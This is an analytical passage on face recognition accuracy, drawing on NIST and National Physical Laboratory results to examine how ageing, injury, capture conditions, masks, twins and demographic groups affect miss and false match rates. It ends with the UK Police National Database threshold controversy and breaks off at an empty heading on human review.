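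A simple regression ignores which scores belong to which person, so it can miss a failure pocket. Suppose everyone's score starts at 4.1 and the threshold is 3.0. Nine people in ten lose 0.05 a year, and the tenth loses 0.55. The tenth person reaches the threshold after two years, and the others after 22. The average loss is 0.1 a year, and at that rate a score would take 11 years to reach the threshold. An agency that relied on the average and renewed photos every ten years would leave the fast-changing group without a usable photo for the last eight years of each cycle.

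Researchers need several photos of each person over a long period to estimate individual rates. With only two or three, a bad photo can look like rapid ageing. The model limits this error by pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the average. It is therefore better at measuring how much people vary than at identifying a fast-ageing person from a few photos.

### Long gaps and young faces

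NIST now ranks algorithms separately on photos taken many years apart. Biometric Update reported that in the February 2023 results, NEC led on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and CloudWalk led on border photos taken at least ten years apart. Idemia had the best overall mugshot result that the article reported. The algorithm that is most accurate on average may therefore not be the best choice for an agency with many old photos.

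More recent results show that the effect of a long gap between photos depends strongly on a person's age at enrolment. Grother presented tests that ran 3.8 million searches against a gallery of 1.6 million border photos, using photos taken 10 to 15 years later. NIST balanced the searches by sex, age group and time gap, so that common kinds of traveller wouldn't dominate the results.

Ten years after enrolment, a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males whom NIST had enrolled as young teenagers. The algorithm was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60 at enrolment. A Panasonic algorithm from August 2023 also missed people enrolled as teenagers more often, but their miss rates rose only slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrolment. Much of the increase may therefore occur in the first ten years, as teenagers become adults. Grother noted that some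 algorithms do much better, so Clearview AI's figures do not represent the industry.

Younger children change even faster. Grother and colleagues warned that the high scores adults receive after a two-year gap do not carry over to children. Apple says that false matches, in which Face ID mistakes one person for another, are also more likely among children under 13, because their distinct facial features may not have fully developed.

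A lower threshold is therefore a poor remedy for children. It would correctly match some whose faces have changed, but it would also match more children to someone else. A new photo raises the right child's score without adding false matches.

### Injury, known mainly from failures

NIST has named injury as a major cause of the remaining errors since the 2018 report by Grother and colleagues. The 2018 and 2021 reports give results on ageing and twins, and the 2021 report also covers side views, but neither addresses other causes of recognition failure. NIST does not appear to have published an error rate for injured faces, and Grother's 2026 slides do not give one.

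The main evidence comes from inspecting failures. NIST staff examined 600 pairs of photos for which at least one of two leading algorithms had failed to place the right person among the top 50 candidates. These were about 0.39% of the 154,549 searches. The staff gave approximate shares:

- About 35% of the pairs included a side view or, more rarely, a rotated image.
- About 30% included a tattoo of a face.
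- About 15% showed two different people whom the records had wrongly given the same identity.
- About 20% included a very poor image. Under the same heading, the staff mentioned "a few cases" with injuries, bandages or heavy cosmetics.

The staff also listed ageing but gave no percentage for it. These counts only weakly support the claim that injury causes a large part of the remaining errors. Even if "a few cases" meant ten injured faces, they would make up less than 2% of the inspected failures. Excluding the side views, tattoos and wrong identities would raise that share only to about 8%.

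A small share of failures can still conceal a severe failure pocket. The miss rate for injured faces is

P(miss | injured) = P(injured | miss) × P(miss) / P(injured)

The unknown is P(injured), the share of all searches that involve an injury. Suppose that six of the 600 failures involved one.

| Share of all searches with an injured face | Number of such searches | Miss rate for injured faces |
|---|---|---|
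| 1% | about 1,545 | 0.39%, the same as the average |
| 0.1% | about 155 | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | about 15 | 39% |

NIST could narrow this range by inspecting a random sample of searches instead of labelling the entire dataset. In a sample of 10,000, inspectors would expect to find about 100 injured faces if the true share was 1%, ten if it was 0.1%, and one if it was 0.01%.

The inspection also leaves out injured people whom both algorithms placed among the top 50 candidates, but with scores too low to pass an automatic gate. *NIST Quality Evaluations* (Grother, 2021) lists injury, surgery and facial hair among the reasons for low scores between photos of the same person. Such failures therefore seem likely, but the slides give no rates for them.

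Grother points out that evaluators can design a test to exclude ageing, for example by using only photos taken a short time apart. Excluding injury is harder, because an injury can change a face suddenly. An evaluator would need to know what happened to each person between the two photos, or have someone inspect the photos.

### People with facial differences

A bruise, a recent burn or an operation changes a face between one photo and the next. Someone born with an unusual facial structure, or injured long before enrolment, may look much the same in both photos. The comparison could then work well, but the person might still fail another step of the identity check.

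Before comparing two photos, the software must find a face. A deployed system may also check the photo's quality and look for signs of an attack, such as a fake face. Any of these steps could reject a genuine person. NIST counts a failure to produce a template as a miss, but its 2018 and 2021 search tests did not evaluate complete live systems such as automatic border gates. A low miss rate in those tests is therefore limited evidence that someone with a facial difference can get through an identity check.

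WIRED's *When Face Recognition Doesn’t Know Your Face Is a Face*, from October 2025, describes a woman with Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the muscles around the face and skull. The camera system at a US driving licence office repeatedly rejected her photo, even after more staff came to help, and she came to believe her facial difference was the cause. WIRED spoke to about half a dozen people with conditions ranging from birthmarks to differences in skull and face structure, who described growing difficulty with identity verification software. Their accounts show serious problems, but so few interviews cannot show how common these problems are or which part of the software is responsible.

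Face Equality International's *FEI 2024 survey results* reports that only 21% of people with facial differences surveyed in late 2024 said face recognition worked every time. One participant reported being unable to make transfers because they could not set up face recognition in a banking app. Another could not open an account because an app did not recognise them as human. Face Equality International's *Facial recognition and the facial difference community* adds that 32% of those who had tried to upload photos or videos of their face to social media had difficulty doing so.

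These percentages are shares of respondents, not error rates. If a system failed at random in 1% of attempts, only about 37% of people would get through 100 attempts without a failure. At 1.5%, about 22% would, which is close to the survey result. To show that facial differences raise the risk, researchers would need to ask similar people without facial differences the same questions, or test both groups on the same systems. Face Equality International, a campaign group, also surveyed its own community, and people who have had trouble may have been more likely to respond.

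The reports of being unable to complete set-up are more informative because they suggest systematic failures. The 21% figure does not separate these from occasional failures.

### What a new photo can fix

Grother and colleagues say the only way to mitigate the effects of ageing is to re-enrol people on a schedule, as governments do when they reissue passports. A newer photo shortens the gap between the images being compared and should raise the similarity score without requiring a lower threshold. An agency could use the experiment's results to set the schedule. SenseTime-004, for example, missed fewer than 1% of people for gaps of up to ten years, whereas Idemia-007 missed about 2% for gaps of up to two years. Teenagers would need new photos sooner than adults.

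An agency must also decide whether to keep the old photos. In 2018, Microsoft-4 failed to rank the right person first in 0.27% of searches when the gallery held only a recent photo of each person, and in 0.19% when it also held earlier ones. But after removing more unsuitable images in 2020, NIST found that galleries with one recent photo were more accurate. That average result may not hold for someone whose latest photo shows a swollen or bandaged face, because an older photo could be a better match once the injury heals. If the agency has replaced the older photo, the system could keep failing to recognise that person after they recover.

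If a system lets in the wrong person and automatically saves that person's photo as the new reference, the intruder may get in more easily next time and the rightful user may have more trouble. Grother and colleagues therefore advise keeping only the latest photo when the agency can trust the identity attached to it.

Re-enrolment also depends on the person coming back. Registered travellers and passport holders have a reason to return, but fugitives do not, and a missing child cannot. About 80% of the people in one of NIST's mugshot galleries had only one photo on file. An agency cannot schedule a new photo of such people, but it can use a better algorithm or have staff review weaker candidate matches.

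A new photo helps someone who has had surgery or a lasting injury since enrolment if the system accepts it, but it doesn't help someone whose face the camera software rejects every time. One participant in the Face Equality International survey was locked out of a bank account until the bank contacted its head office to turn off face recognition. Another had given up on the technology and dreaded the day when banks would offer no other way to verify customers.

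## Pose, resolution and other capture conditions

If a new photo is dark, blurred or taken from the side, a system can fail to recognise someone even when their enrolled photo is recent and their face has not changed. Unlike ageing and injury, which affect particular people wherever they go, a badly placed camera affects everyone who uses it, so a failure pocket can be a location.

### The capture envelope

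In the 2026 talk, Grother put the capture envelope at about 5 degrees of yaw (turning the head left or right), 5 degrees of pitch (raising or lowering it) and 8 degrees of roll (tilting it towards a shoulder). The envelope also covers lighting, expression, resolution, blur, closed eyes, compression, distortion and occlusion (something hiding part of the face).

Five degrees is a very slight turn, and modern software can cope with much more. The same three limits appear in the international standard for taking good face photographs, according to a presentation by Secure Identity, LLC. In an earlier talk, Grother (2024) noted that face recognition can handle photos well outside the standard specifications.

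Grother added a 2004 self-portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photos. With 15 algorithms from about 2023, photos with the head turned 50 and 60 degrees returned the portrait in first place with a high score. In the 2026 version, with ten algorithms, a full side view (90 degrees) taken ten years after the portrait and a photo with 55 degrees of pitch did the same. Three other photos remained difficult. One did not return the portrait in the top 50, another returned it with only one algorithm, in 15th place, and the third produced a correct but weak match. The searches prove that software can match a side view in a very large gallery, but photos of one person are not enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

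### The same algorithms on different photos

In 2021, Grother and colleagues measured how often face recognition searches find the right person, using five types of photo and galleries of 1.6 million people. The table shows the miss rates of four algorithms. "Strict" means a threshold at which one in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery still returns a match. "None" means there is no threshold, so a search succeeds if the right person ranks first, whatever the score.

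| Algorithm | Threshold | Mugshot | Webcam | Border lane | Kiosk | Side view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime-005 | None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| SenseTime-005 | Strict | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| NEC-3 | None | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 12.0% | 35.2% |
| NEC-3 | Strict | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 66.8% | 82.4% |
| Paravision-007 | None | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
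| Paravision-007 | Strict | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Cogent-004 | None | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 11.3% | 92.2% |
| Cogent-004 | Strict | 3.3% | 5.1% | 2.2% | 45.6% | 99.7% |

The mugshot results are a poor guide to the kiosk and side-view results. NEC-3 and SenseTime-005 have the same rounded miss rates on mugshots, but at the strict threshold NEC-3 misses two-thirds of people at kiosks and SenseTime-005 misses about a tenth. Without a threshold, Cogent-004 is almost as accurate as SenseTime-005 on mugshots but fails on nearly all side views.

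The first two types of photo and the side views come from police custody, and NIST searched for them in a gallery of mugshots. The border and kiosk photos come from travellers, and NIST searched for them in a gallery of portraits from immigration applications. The fairest comparison is therefore between border lanes and kiosks. Both types of photo measure only 320 by 240 pixels and often have poor lighting, so low resolution alone cannot explain why SenseTime-005 missed 41 times as many people at kiosks as at border lanes when no threshold applied.

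The kiosk's design explains much of the difference. Its camera sits above a touchscreen and takes the picture without telling travellers to look up or waiting until they do. Many are looking down at the screen, some by more than 45 degrees. The camera also cuts off some tall people's faces, often just above the eyes, and captures only the top of some short people's faces. Nobody intended these photos for automatic recognition. At such a kiosk, a traveller's height can cause systematic failures that an adjustable camera mount would prevent.

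Newer results suggest that developers have made more progress with turned heads than with kiosks. In 2023 NIST added a one-to-one test in which the head is turned at least 45 degrees in one of the photos. Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST's new high-angle dataset* reported a best false non-match rate of 0.25% (the article gives 0.0025 and calls it a percentage, but it is a proportion). Kiosk photos remain much harder, with a best miss rate of 3.34% in October 2026, even with a looser limit on false matches. A cropped photo may not contain the eyes or mouth, while a turned head still shows half the face in detail.

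Face recognition algorithms still rank differently depending on the angle of the head. In March 2026, an algorithm from the US company ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate on mugshots but ranked 14th on photos with the head turned at least 45 degrees, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

### Wrong answers with high scores

Grother's slides show that a poor photo can raise the scores of strangers as well as make the system miss the right person. As the head turns further from the camera, the false match rate and the false non-match rate both rise. In another example, a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a larger picture of a different person. Passport photos are commonly 640 by 480 pixels, which is 400 times as many.

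A neural network produces a feature vector for any image it accepts, even one with almost no facial detail. The vectors of two poor images may therefore reflect shared traits such as blur or a side view more than who is in them. This explanation is plausible but not established, though Grother and colleagues describe similar errors in which algorithms match different people because of similar thin-framed glasses or similar patterns of hair across the face.

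A large gallery magnifies the effect. If very small photos raised the false match rate from one in a million to one in 100,000, a search of 10,000 people for someone who isn't enrolled would return a stranger about 9.5% of the time instead of 1%. An operator who sees only the scores cannot tell these false matches from genuine ones.

Raising the threshold removes the false matches but causes more misses. NEC-3 ranked the right person first in 88% of kiosk searches, but only 33.2% of searches returned that person above the strict threshold, so in at least 55% of searches the right person came first but scored too low. Paravision-007 ranked the right person first for about 90% of kiosk photos and 93% of side views, but none of those matches scored above the strict threshold. This would happen if a few strangers scored as high as the best genuine matches, although a fault in how the software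 calculates scores could have the same effect.

NIST also inspected false matches among mugshots. It combined the 1,000 highest-scoring false pairs from each of three algorithms, which gave 1,839 different pairs, and removed 57 (3%) that had clear faults. Thirteen included a side view, 14 a tattoo of a face and 12 a second person in the background. In six, the software had detected the face of Bob Marley or Che Guevara on a T-shirt instead of the wearer's. Reviewers found it very difficult to sort the remaining pairs into twins, lookalikes and people enrolled under two identities. Poor images are therefore a minor known source of high-scoring false matches in a collection of mostly good portraits, but they could matter much more where many images are poor.

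### What cleaning a test removes

In March 2020, NIST removed images from its mugshot tests that it thought did not belong there. Most were side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the subject. Every algorithm's measured miss rate fell, although the software had not changed.

Removing them was justified because face recognition software cannot match a person to a tattoo of somebody else. Grother and colleagues calculated from the 600 inspected failures described earlier that tattoos and wrong identity labels alone kept miss rates from falling below about 0.18%. This floor obscures differences between the best algorithms. If two algorithms truly miss 0.05% and 0.10% of people, adding 0.18 percentage points gives 0.23% and 0.28%, so the algorithm with twice as many errors looks only about a fifth worse.

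Some algorithms can match side views, and real databases contain them, so removing them from the mugshot test leaves out useful information. NIST partly makes up for this by testing side views separately, with 100,000 searches for enrolled people, but those results are missing when only the mugshot result is quoted.

NIST found unsuitable images by inspecting the failures of leading algorithms. If it removed only those images, any side views that the algorithms matched stayed in the test and counted as successes, making the corrected miss rate slightly too low. Evaluators can avoid this by applying the same rule to every image, whether or not the search succeeded.

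NIST advises users to add an operational error rate to all its published miss rates, to account for images in a real database that nobody can match. Some contain no face or several people, some are sideways or upside down, and some files will not open. If u is the share of searches affected by such images and m is the miss rate on the rest, the overall miss rate is

u + (1 − u)m

If m is 0.1% and u is 0.5%, the system misses about 0.6% of people, and five-sixths of those misses come from images that the test left out. A better algorithm would barely help, so the agency would do more good by finding and replacing the faulty records. A person whose only enrolled image is a tattoo will be missed in every search until the agency replaces it.

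### Masks as a natural experiment

The COVID-19 pandemic made masked faces, previously a rare capture condition, common within a few months. In July 2020, NIST published a study of 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. NIST drew masks digitally on existing photos so it could compare results for the same photos with and without a mask. This comparison is cleaner than the one between kiosks and border lanes, where the travellers also differ.

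The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked photos and about 5% of masked ones. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked photos. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more misses. If half of an airport's passengers had worn masks, one of the best algorithms would have missed about 2.7% of passengers, nine times its rate without masks, but its score on the old benchmark would have stayed the same.

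False matches, by contrast, stayed level or fell slightly in NIST's study, so covering part of a face does not always produce the high-scoring errors seen with turned heads. The result may depend on the system. Apple warns that using Face ID with a mask further increases the chance of a false match for people already at higher risk, such as twins.

NIST tested newer algorithms later in 2020 and found that some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. Developers can evidently respond quickly once they know about a condition and can create training images for it. However, digital masks cannot reproduce every fabric, fit and shadow of real ones.

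### From the benchmark to the street

Companies often present NIST results as evidence of how their products will perform in use. IDEMIA Public Security, for example, calls NIST's search test one of the industry's most "operationally relevant" evaluations. The main objection to using the results this way is that street cameras film people who are walking, may be looking elsewhere and have not agreed to pose. The test does not cover video or complete live systems.

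Defenders of the benchmark can reply that its photos come from real police and immigration work and that developers have not seen them. It is also large enough to measure very low error rates. With 154,549 searches and an observed miss rate of 0.2%, NIST can be 99% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.228%. A street trial with a few hundred volunteers cannot measure error rates that precisely.

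This precision applies only to the kind of photo in the test. The main disagreement is over whether results carry over to other kinds, and NIST's rankings suggest that they do only partly. At the strict threshold, NEC-3 ranked 5th on mugshots and nearly as high on somewhat worse photos (6th on webcam photos and 9th on those from border lanes), but 74th on the worst photos, which came from kiosks.

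The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test under conditions closer to real use. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran the software on video that London's Metropolitan Police had recorded during five live deployments in 2022. In these deployments, 401 volunteers walked among the public past the cameras, each instructed to make ten passes. With a watchlist of 18,000 photos and a threshold that some police deployments have used, the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time.

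The hit rate varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day in Piccadilly Circus, a statistically significant difference. The miss rate was therefore more than twice as high that day in Oxford Street (16% versus 7%), with the same software and threshold. An officer choosing where to put a camera would not see this difference in an average over all five deployments.

A miss rate of 11% is far above the 0.12% that the best algorithm achieved in NIST's 2023 mugshot searches, but street conditions may not explain the whole gap, because the algorithms, galleries and limits on false positives also differ. The London test was easier than ordinary use in some respects. All the recording days were bright and sunny, and the enrolled photos were good custody-style portraits taken for the study. Volunteers did not have to look at the camera, but the organisers asked them not to look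 down at their phones, and lowered heads are one of the main causes of misses at kiosks. However, volunteers could wear sunhats and sunglasses, and some did.

The laboratory estimated the false alert rate at about one in 5,700 passes. This estimate is much less certain than the recognition rate, because only three volunteers triggered a false alert, even with a tenfold larger watchlist. A benchmark with hundreds of thousands of searches measures such rare errors better, but a street test is more likely to reveal conditions the benchmark omits.

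### Rejecting unsuitable photos

The simplest remedy is to take better photos. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* evaluated 36 algorithms from 16 suppliers on video. According to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*, its advice included using good still photos for matching, limiting the gallery to necessary people and having specialists design the lighting and camera positions. An agency can help people without lowering the threshold by moving a kiosk's camera to eye level or making it wait until the traveller looks up.

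A system can also check each photo and ask for another if it falls outside the range of conditions the system can handle. NIST has tested software that detects specific defects, most often by checking the number of faces, the three head angles, whether the eyes are closed and the distance between them. All the algorithms had some success. But Grother and colleagues doubted that keeping only a person's best photo would help if the software judging quality was imperfect and unvalidated.

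The limits should probably be stricter for enrolment than for searches. A poor gallery photo can cause a miss in every later search, whereas a person at a gate can usually try again. *Impact of Head Pose Angles on Face Image Quality and Recognition Performance* (2026) makes the same distinction. Passport photos must be frontal, but it is an open question how far a probe can deviate from a frontal pose without harming recognition. Applying the 5-degree rule to every probe would reject many photos that current algorithms can match.

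The case for rejecting images that contain too little information is stronger. Klare's rule of thumb in *Cautions and Optimisms* (2023) is that if a person cannot make out who or what is in an image, an algorithm probably cannot either. Klare works for Rank One Computing, a face recognition company with an interest in how customers use its software, but the rule fits Grother's warning about tiny images and confident false matches.

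Rejecting photos can make a system look more accurate without helping anyone. If the software rejects a share r of photos and misses a share m of those it accepts, the full miss rate is

r + (1 − r)m

NIST counts a photo as missed if the algorithm rejects it, meaning it produces no template. In 2021, the algorithm Cognitec-2 rejected 92.4% of side views and missed 94.9% overall. It missed only about a third of the side views it accepted, and an evaluator who left out the rejected photos would report that figure instead. SenseTime-005 rejected 4.1% of side views, which accounted for most of its 5.9% overall miss rate. It missed only about 1.9% of those it accepted.

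The same people may be turned away each time. A kiosk that requires the whole face to be in the frame will keep rejecting a traveller who is too tall for its camera, and a strict limit on head angle will do the same to someone who cannot hold their head straight. These people need an adjustable camera or help from staff. An operator can find these failure pockets by recording the reason for each rejection and the result of the next attempt.

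In a watchlist search, a person may want their photo to be rejected. For example, somebody applying for a visa under a false name could submit a poor photo to avoid a match with an earlier application. Grother and colleagues therefore recommend that when the system cannot produce a template from a photo in such a search, officials investigate as if it had raised a false alarm. Honest applicants with poor cameras or unusual faces would then also undergo extra checks.

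## Demographic groups, twins and the choice of threshold

Even with good photographs, the risk of a false match depends on the similarity scores the software gives when it compares a person's face with strangers' faces. These scores vary between demographic groups, so a system with one threshold for everybody has a different false match rate for each group.

### One threshold, many false match rates

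Most pairs of strangers score far below the threshold. The false match rate depends on the few pairs that score highest, so a small shift in a group's scores can change the rate greatly. Suppose that strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the threshold is 3.0. If the average score is 1.0, the threshold is four standard deviations above it, and about 3 pairs in 100,000 produce a false match. The table shows the rates for groups with slightly lower or higher average scores.

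| Average score between strangers in the group | False matches per 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 1.00 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 23 |
| 1.50 | 135 |

The highest rate is about 400 times the lowest, although the average scores differ by only 0.75. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, but small differences in average score still produce large differences in rate whenever the threshold is far out in the tail.

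NIST uses heat maps to show false match rates at a fixed threshold. Each row is the demographic group of the person in one photo, each column is the group of the person in the other, and the colour of each cell gives the rate for that pair of groups. Two sexes, five age bands and five regions of birth make 50 groups, so each map has 2,500 cells. The highest rates tend to be on or near the diagonal, where the two people have the same sex, a similar age and the same region of birth.

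A test that pairs strangers at random mostly compares people from different demographic groups. With 50 groups of equal size, only 2% of random pairs come from the same group. If the false match rate were 100 in 100,000 within groups and 1 in 100,000 between them, the average would be about 3 in 100,000. A buyer who saw only this average would underestimate the risk of a false match between two people of the same group by a factor of more than 30.

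False positive rates also differ between demographic groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face comparison company CaraComp, cites the Federation of American Scientists as reporting that in March 2025 the leading system had a far higher false positive rate for women over 65 from West Africa than for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe, by a factor of 358. If the men's rate were 0.3 in 100,000, the women's would be about 107 in 100,000, or about 36 times a nominal rate of 3 in 100,000.

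Differences in error rates between demographic groups depend on the algorithm as well as the faces. In a 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST found that many algorithms produced more false positives for East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several algorithms developed in China did not. Differences in the training photographs are a plausible explanation.

Public debate about the subject often goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The programs did not compare one photo with another, so these percentages do not directly measure false matches. The study's lasting contribution was to show why evaluators should examine traits in combination, such as sex and skin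 type.

### Twins

Identical twins are the extreme case of two people whose faces get high similarity scores when compared. About four in every 1,000 births produce identical twins, so roughly 0.8% of people are born with an identical twin.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the software that British police use to search custody photos, happened to include one pair of twins. The software never mistook one twin for the other, but its score for a photo of one compared with a photo of the other was within the range typical of two photos of the same person. The correct twin can still rank first if both are in the gallery, but if only one is, a search for the other will probably return the wrong twin. A threshold high enough to prevent this would also reject many genuine matches.

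The laboratory excluded comparisons between the twins from its false positive results. This is reasonable when comparing demographic groups, because one pair could distort the result for the twins' own group, but it also lowers the measured rate. The twins probably account for about 20 of the 3,914 searches for people who were not enrolled. If all 20 had returned the other twin, they would have added about 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate, which was 0.2% at one of the stricter thresholds.

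Twins can matter even more when a system is supposed to make very few false matches. Suppose that 0.8% of the people being searched for have an identical twin, and that in a tenth of those cases only the twin is enrolled. About 0.08% of all searches would then return the twin, which is most of the 0.1% allowed by a limit of one false positive in 1,000 searches. An operator who needs to tell twins apart has to use something other than the face, such as fingerprints.

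### The Police National Database

The UK's Police National Database lets police forces search about 19 million custody photos. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 face searches a month, typically using stills from CCTV, phones, doorbells or social media. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the search algorithm, which is made by Cognitec.

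The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, including custody-style portraits, phone photos, ordinary digital photos and selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photos, with around 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose photo had been left out.

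Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.91%). This figure cannot reveal a problem with false positives, because it covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. The results were very different in searches for people who were not in the gallery.

| Threshold | Enrolled people found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
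|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the algorithm returned the true match in over 99% of searches. It does not give the setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose it. In the table, the algorithm found more than 99% of enrolled people only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police setting is in that range.

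The most widely quoted false positive rates for demographic groups, including 0.04% for White people and 9.9% for Black women, are for a threshold of 0.80. If police use a lower threshold, the rates are higher. At 0.75, a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a stranger 38.5% of the time.

Lowering the threshold also makes the groups look more equal if an evaluator considers only the ratio of their false positive rates. Black women's rate was about 99 times that of White women at a threshold of 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and 5 times at 0.70. But the difference between the two rates grew from about 10 percentage points to 57.

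#### How certain the differences are

The false positive rate of 0.04% for White volunteers has a standard error of 0.04%. We would expect an error as large as the estimate if one volunteer had produced all the false positives, and the numbers are consistent with just one search having returned a false positive. Any ratio with this rate as its denominator is therefore very uncertain, including the claim that false positives are almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women.

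It is much more certain that the difference is large. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the 0.1% measured for White women.

The standard error also suggests that false positives recur for the same people. The test included 60 Black women, with about ten searches each. If the searches had been independent, each with a 9.9% chance of a false positive, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points, less than half the reported figure. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between searches for the same woman. After one false positive, a different photo of her would therefore have had a nearly 50% chance of producing another, so taking a second photo would not help much.

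#### Black women and the limits of single categories

At the 0.80 threshold, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women. But it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, whose rate was below the average for all volunteers. An evaluator who examined ethnicity and sex separately would have underestimated the error rate in the failure pocket by about half and wrongly included Black men in it.

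The pattern does not hold for women in general either. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women (5.3% and 3.0%), although that difference could easily be due to chance. Rates also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Young Black women may therefore have the highest rate, but dividing 60 women into four age bands would leave only about 15 in each, too few to test this.

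A strict threshold can replace a gap between groups in false positives with a gap in misses. At the 0.90 threshold, nobody triggered a false positive, but the system missed 17% of enrolled Black men, compared with 9.5% of White men and 1% of Asian men. Overall, the difference between Black and White people in the share the system found was statistically significant.

### Who appears among the candidates

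In a retrospective search, a false positive harms the enrolled person whom the system returns, who may become a suspect. It does not directly harm the person in the probe. Most of the false candidates in the laboratory's test belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the probe.

The laboratory estimated who would rank first in the search results when the person searched for is not enrolled, assuming the probes had the same mix of sexes and ethnic groups as people arrested by the police.

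| Group | Share of searches | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

Black women make up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. The threshold increases their share of the false top candidates, but it reduces the number of times a Black woman is ranked first from about 40 per 1,000 searches to about 12, because only 13% of searches return anybody.

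The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the candidate list more than the algorithm's bias does. White men, for example, make up 4% of the false top candidates when all groups are searched for equally often, but 29% when groups are searched for in proportion to their arrests. The bias still matters, because it explains why Black women appear nine times as often as their share of the searches would suggest.

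These estimates use the test's gallery, which contained equal numbers from each group. The national database is about a hundred times larger and has a different demographic mix. If that mix follows the arrest figures, and false matches occur independently and only within a person's own group, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 9.9% to about 49% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 8% for White women. The ratio between the two rates would fall because the database would contain over 13 times as many photos of White women as of Black women. This calculation is too crude to be a forecast, particularly because the same people tend to cause repeated false matches, but it shows that the test's rates may be far below those for a database of 19 million images.

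### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Problems were apparent well before the 2025 report. According to Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office tested the system a year after a 2021 upgrade and found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that the current system was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under.

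The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

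In the laboratory's results, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would make the system miss only 16 more people in every 1,000 searches for someone enrolled, and would prevent about 25 false positives in every 1,000 searches for someone who is not. The same change could remove many more genuine matches in police work. The volunteers' photos were generally sharp and well posed, while a blurred CCTV image produces a lower score even when the match is correct.

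The fall from 56% to 14% does not settle the argument, because a "potential match" may be right or wrong. If most of the lost matches were false, police mainly lost leads that would have wasted their time or brought innocent people under suspicion. If most were correct, the stricter setting left many offenders unidentified. The council could have found out by investigating a random sample of the matches returned only at the lower threshold and recording how many were correct.

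According to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report that December. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

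The Home Office has bought another algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". This is a weak assurance by itself, because the old algorithm also had such a setting for false positives. At a threshold of 0.85, the differences between groups were not statistically significant in a test of 401 people, even though the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women. A buyer needs to know how many genuine matches the new algorithm finds at those settings, and how large a difference between groups had to be for the new algorithm's test to detect it.

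### Human review as a safeguard

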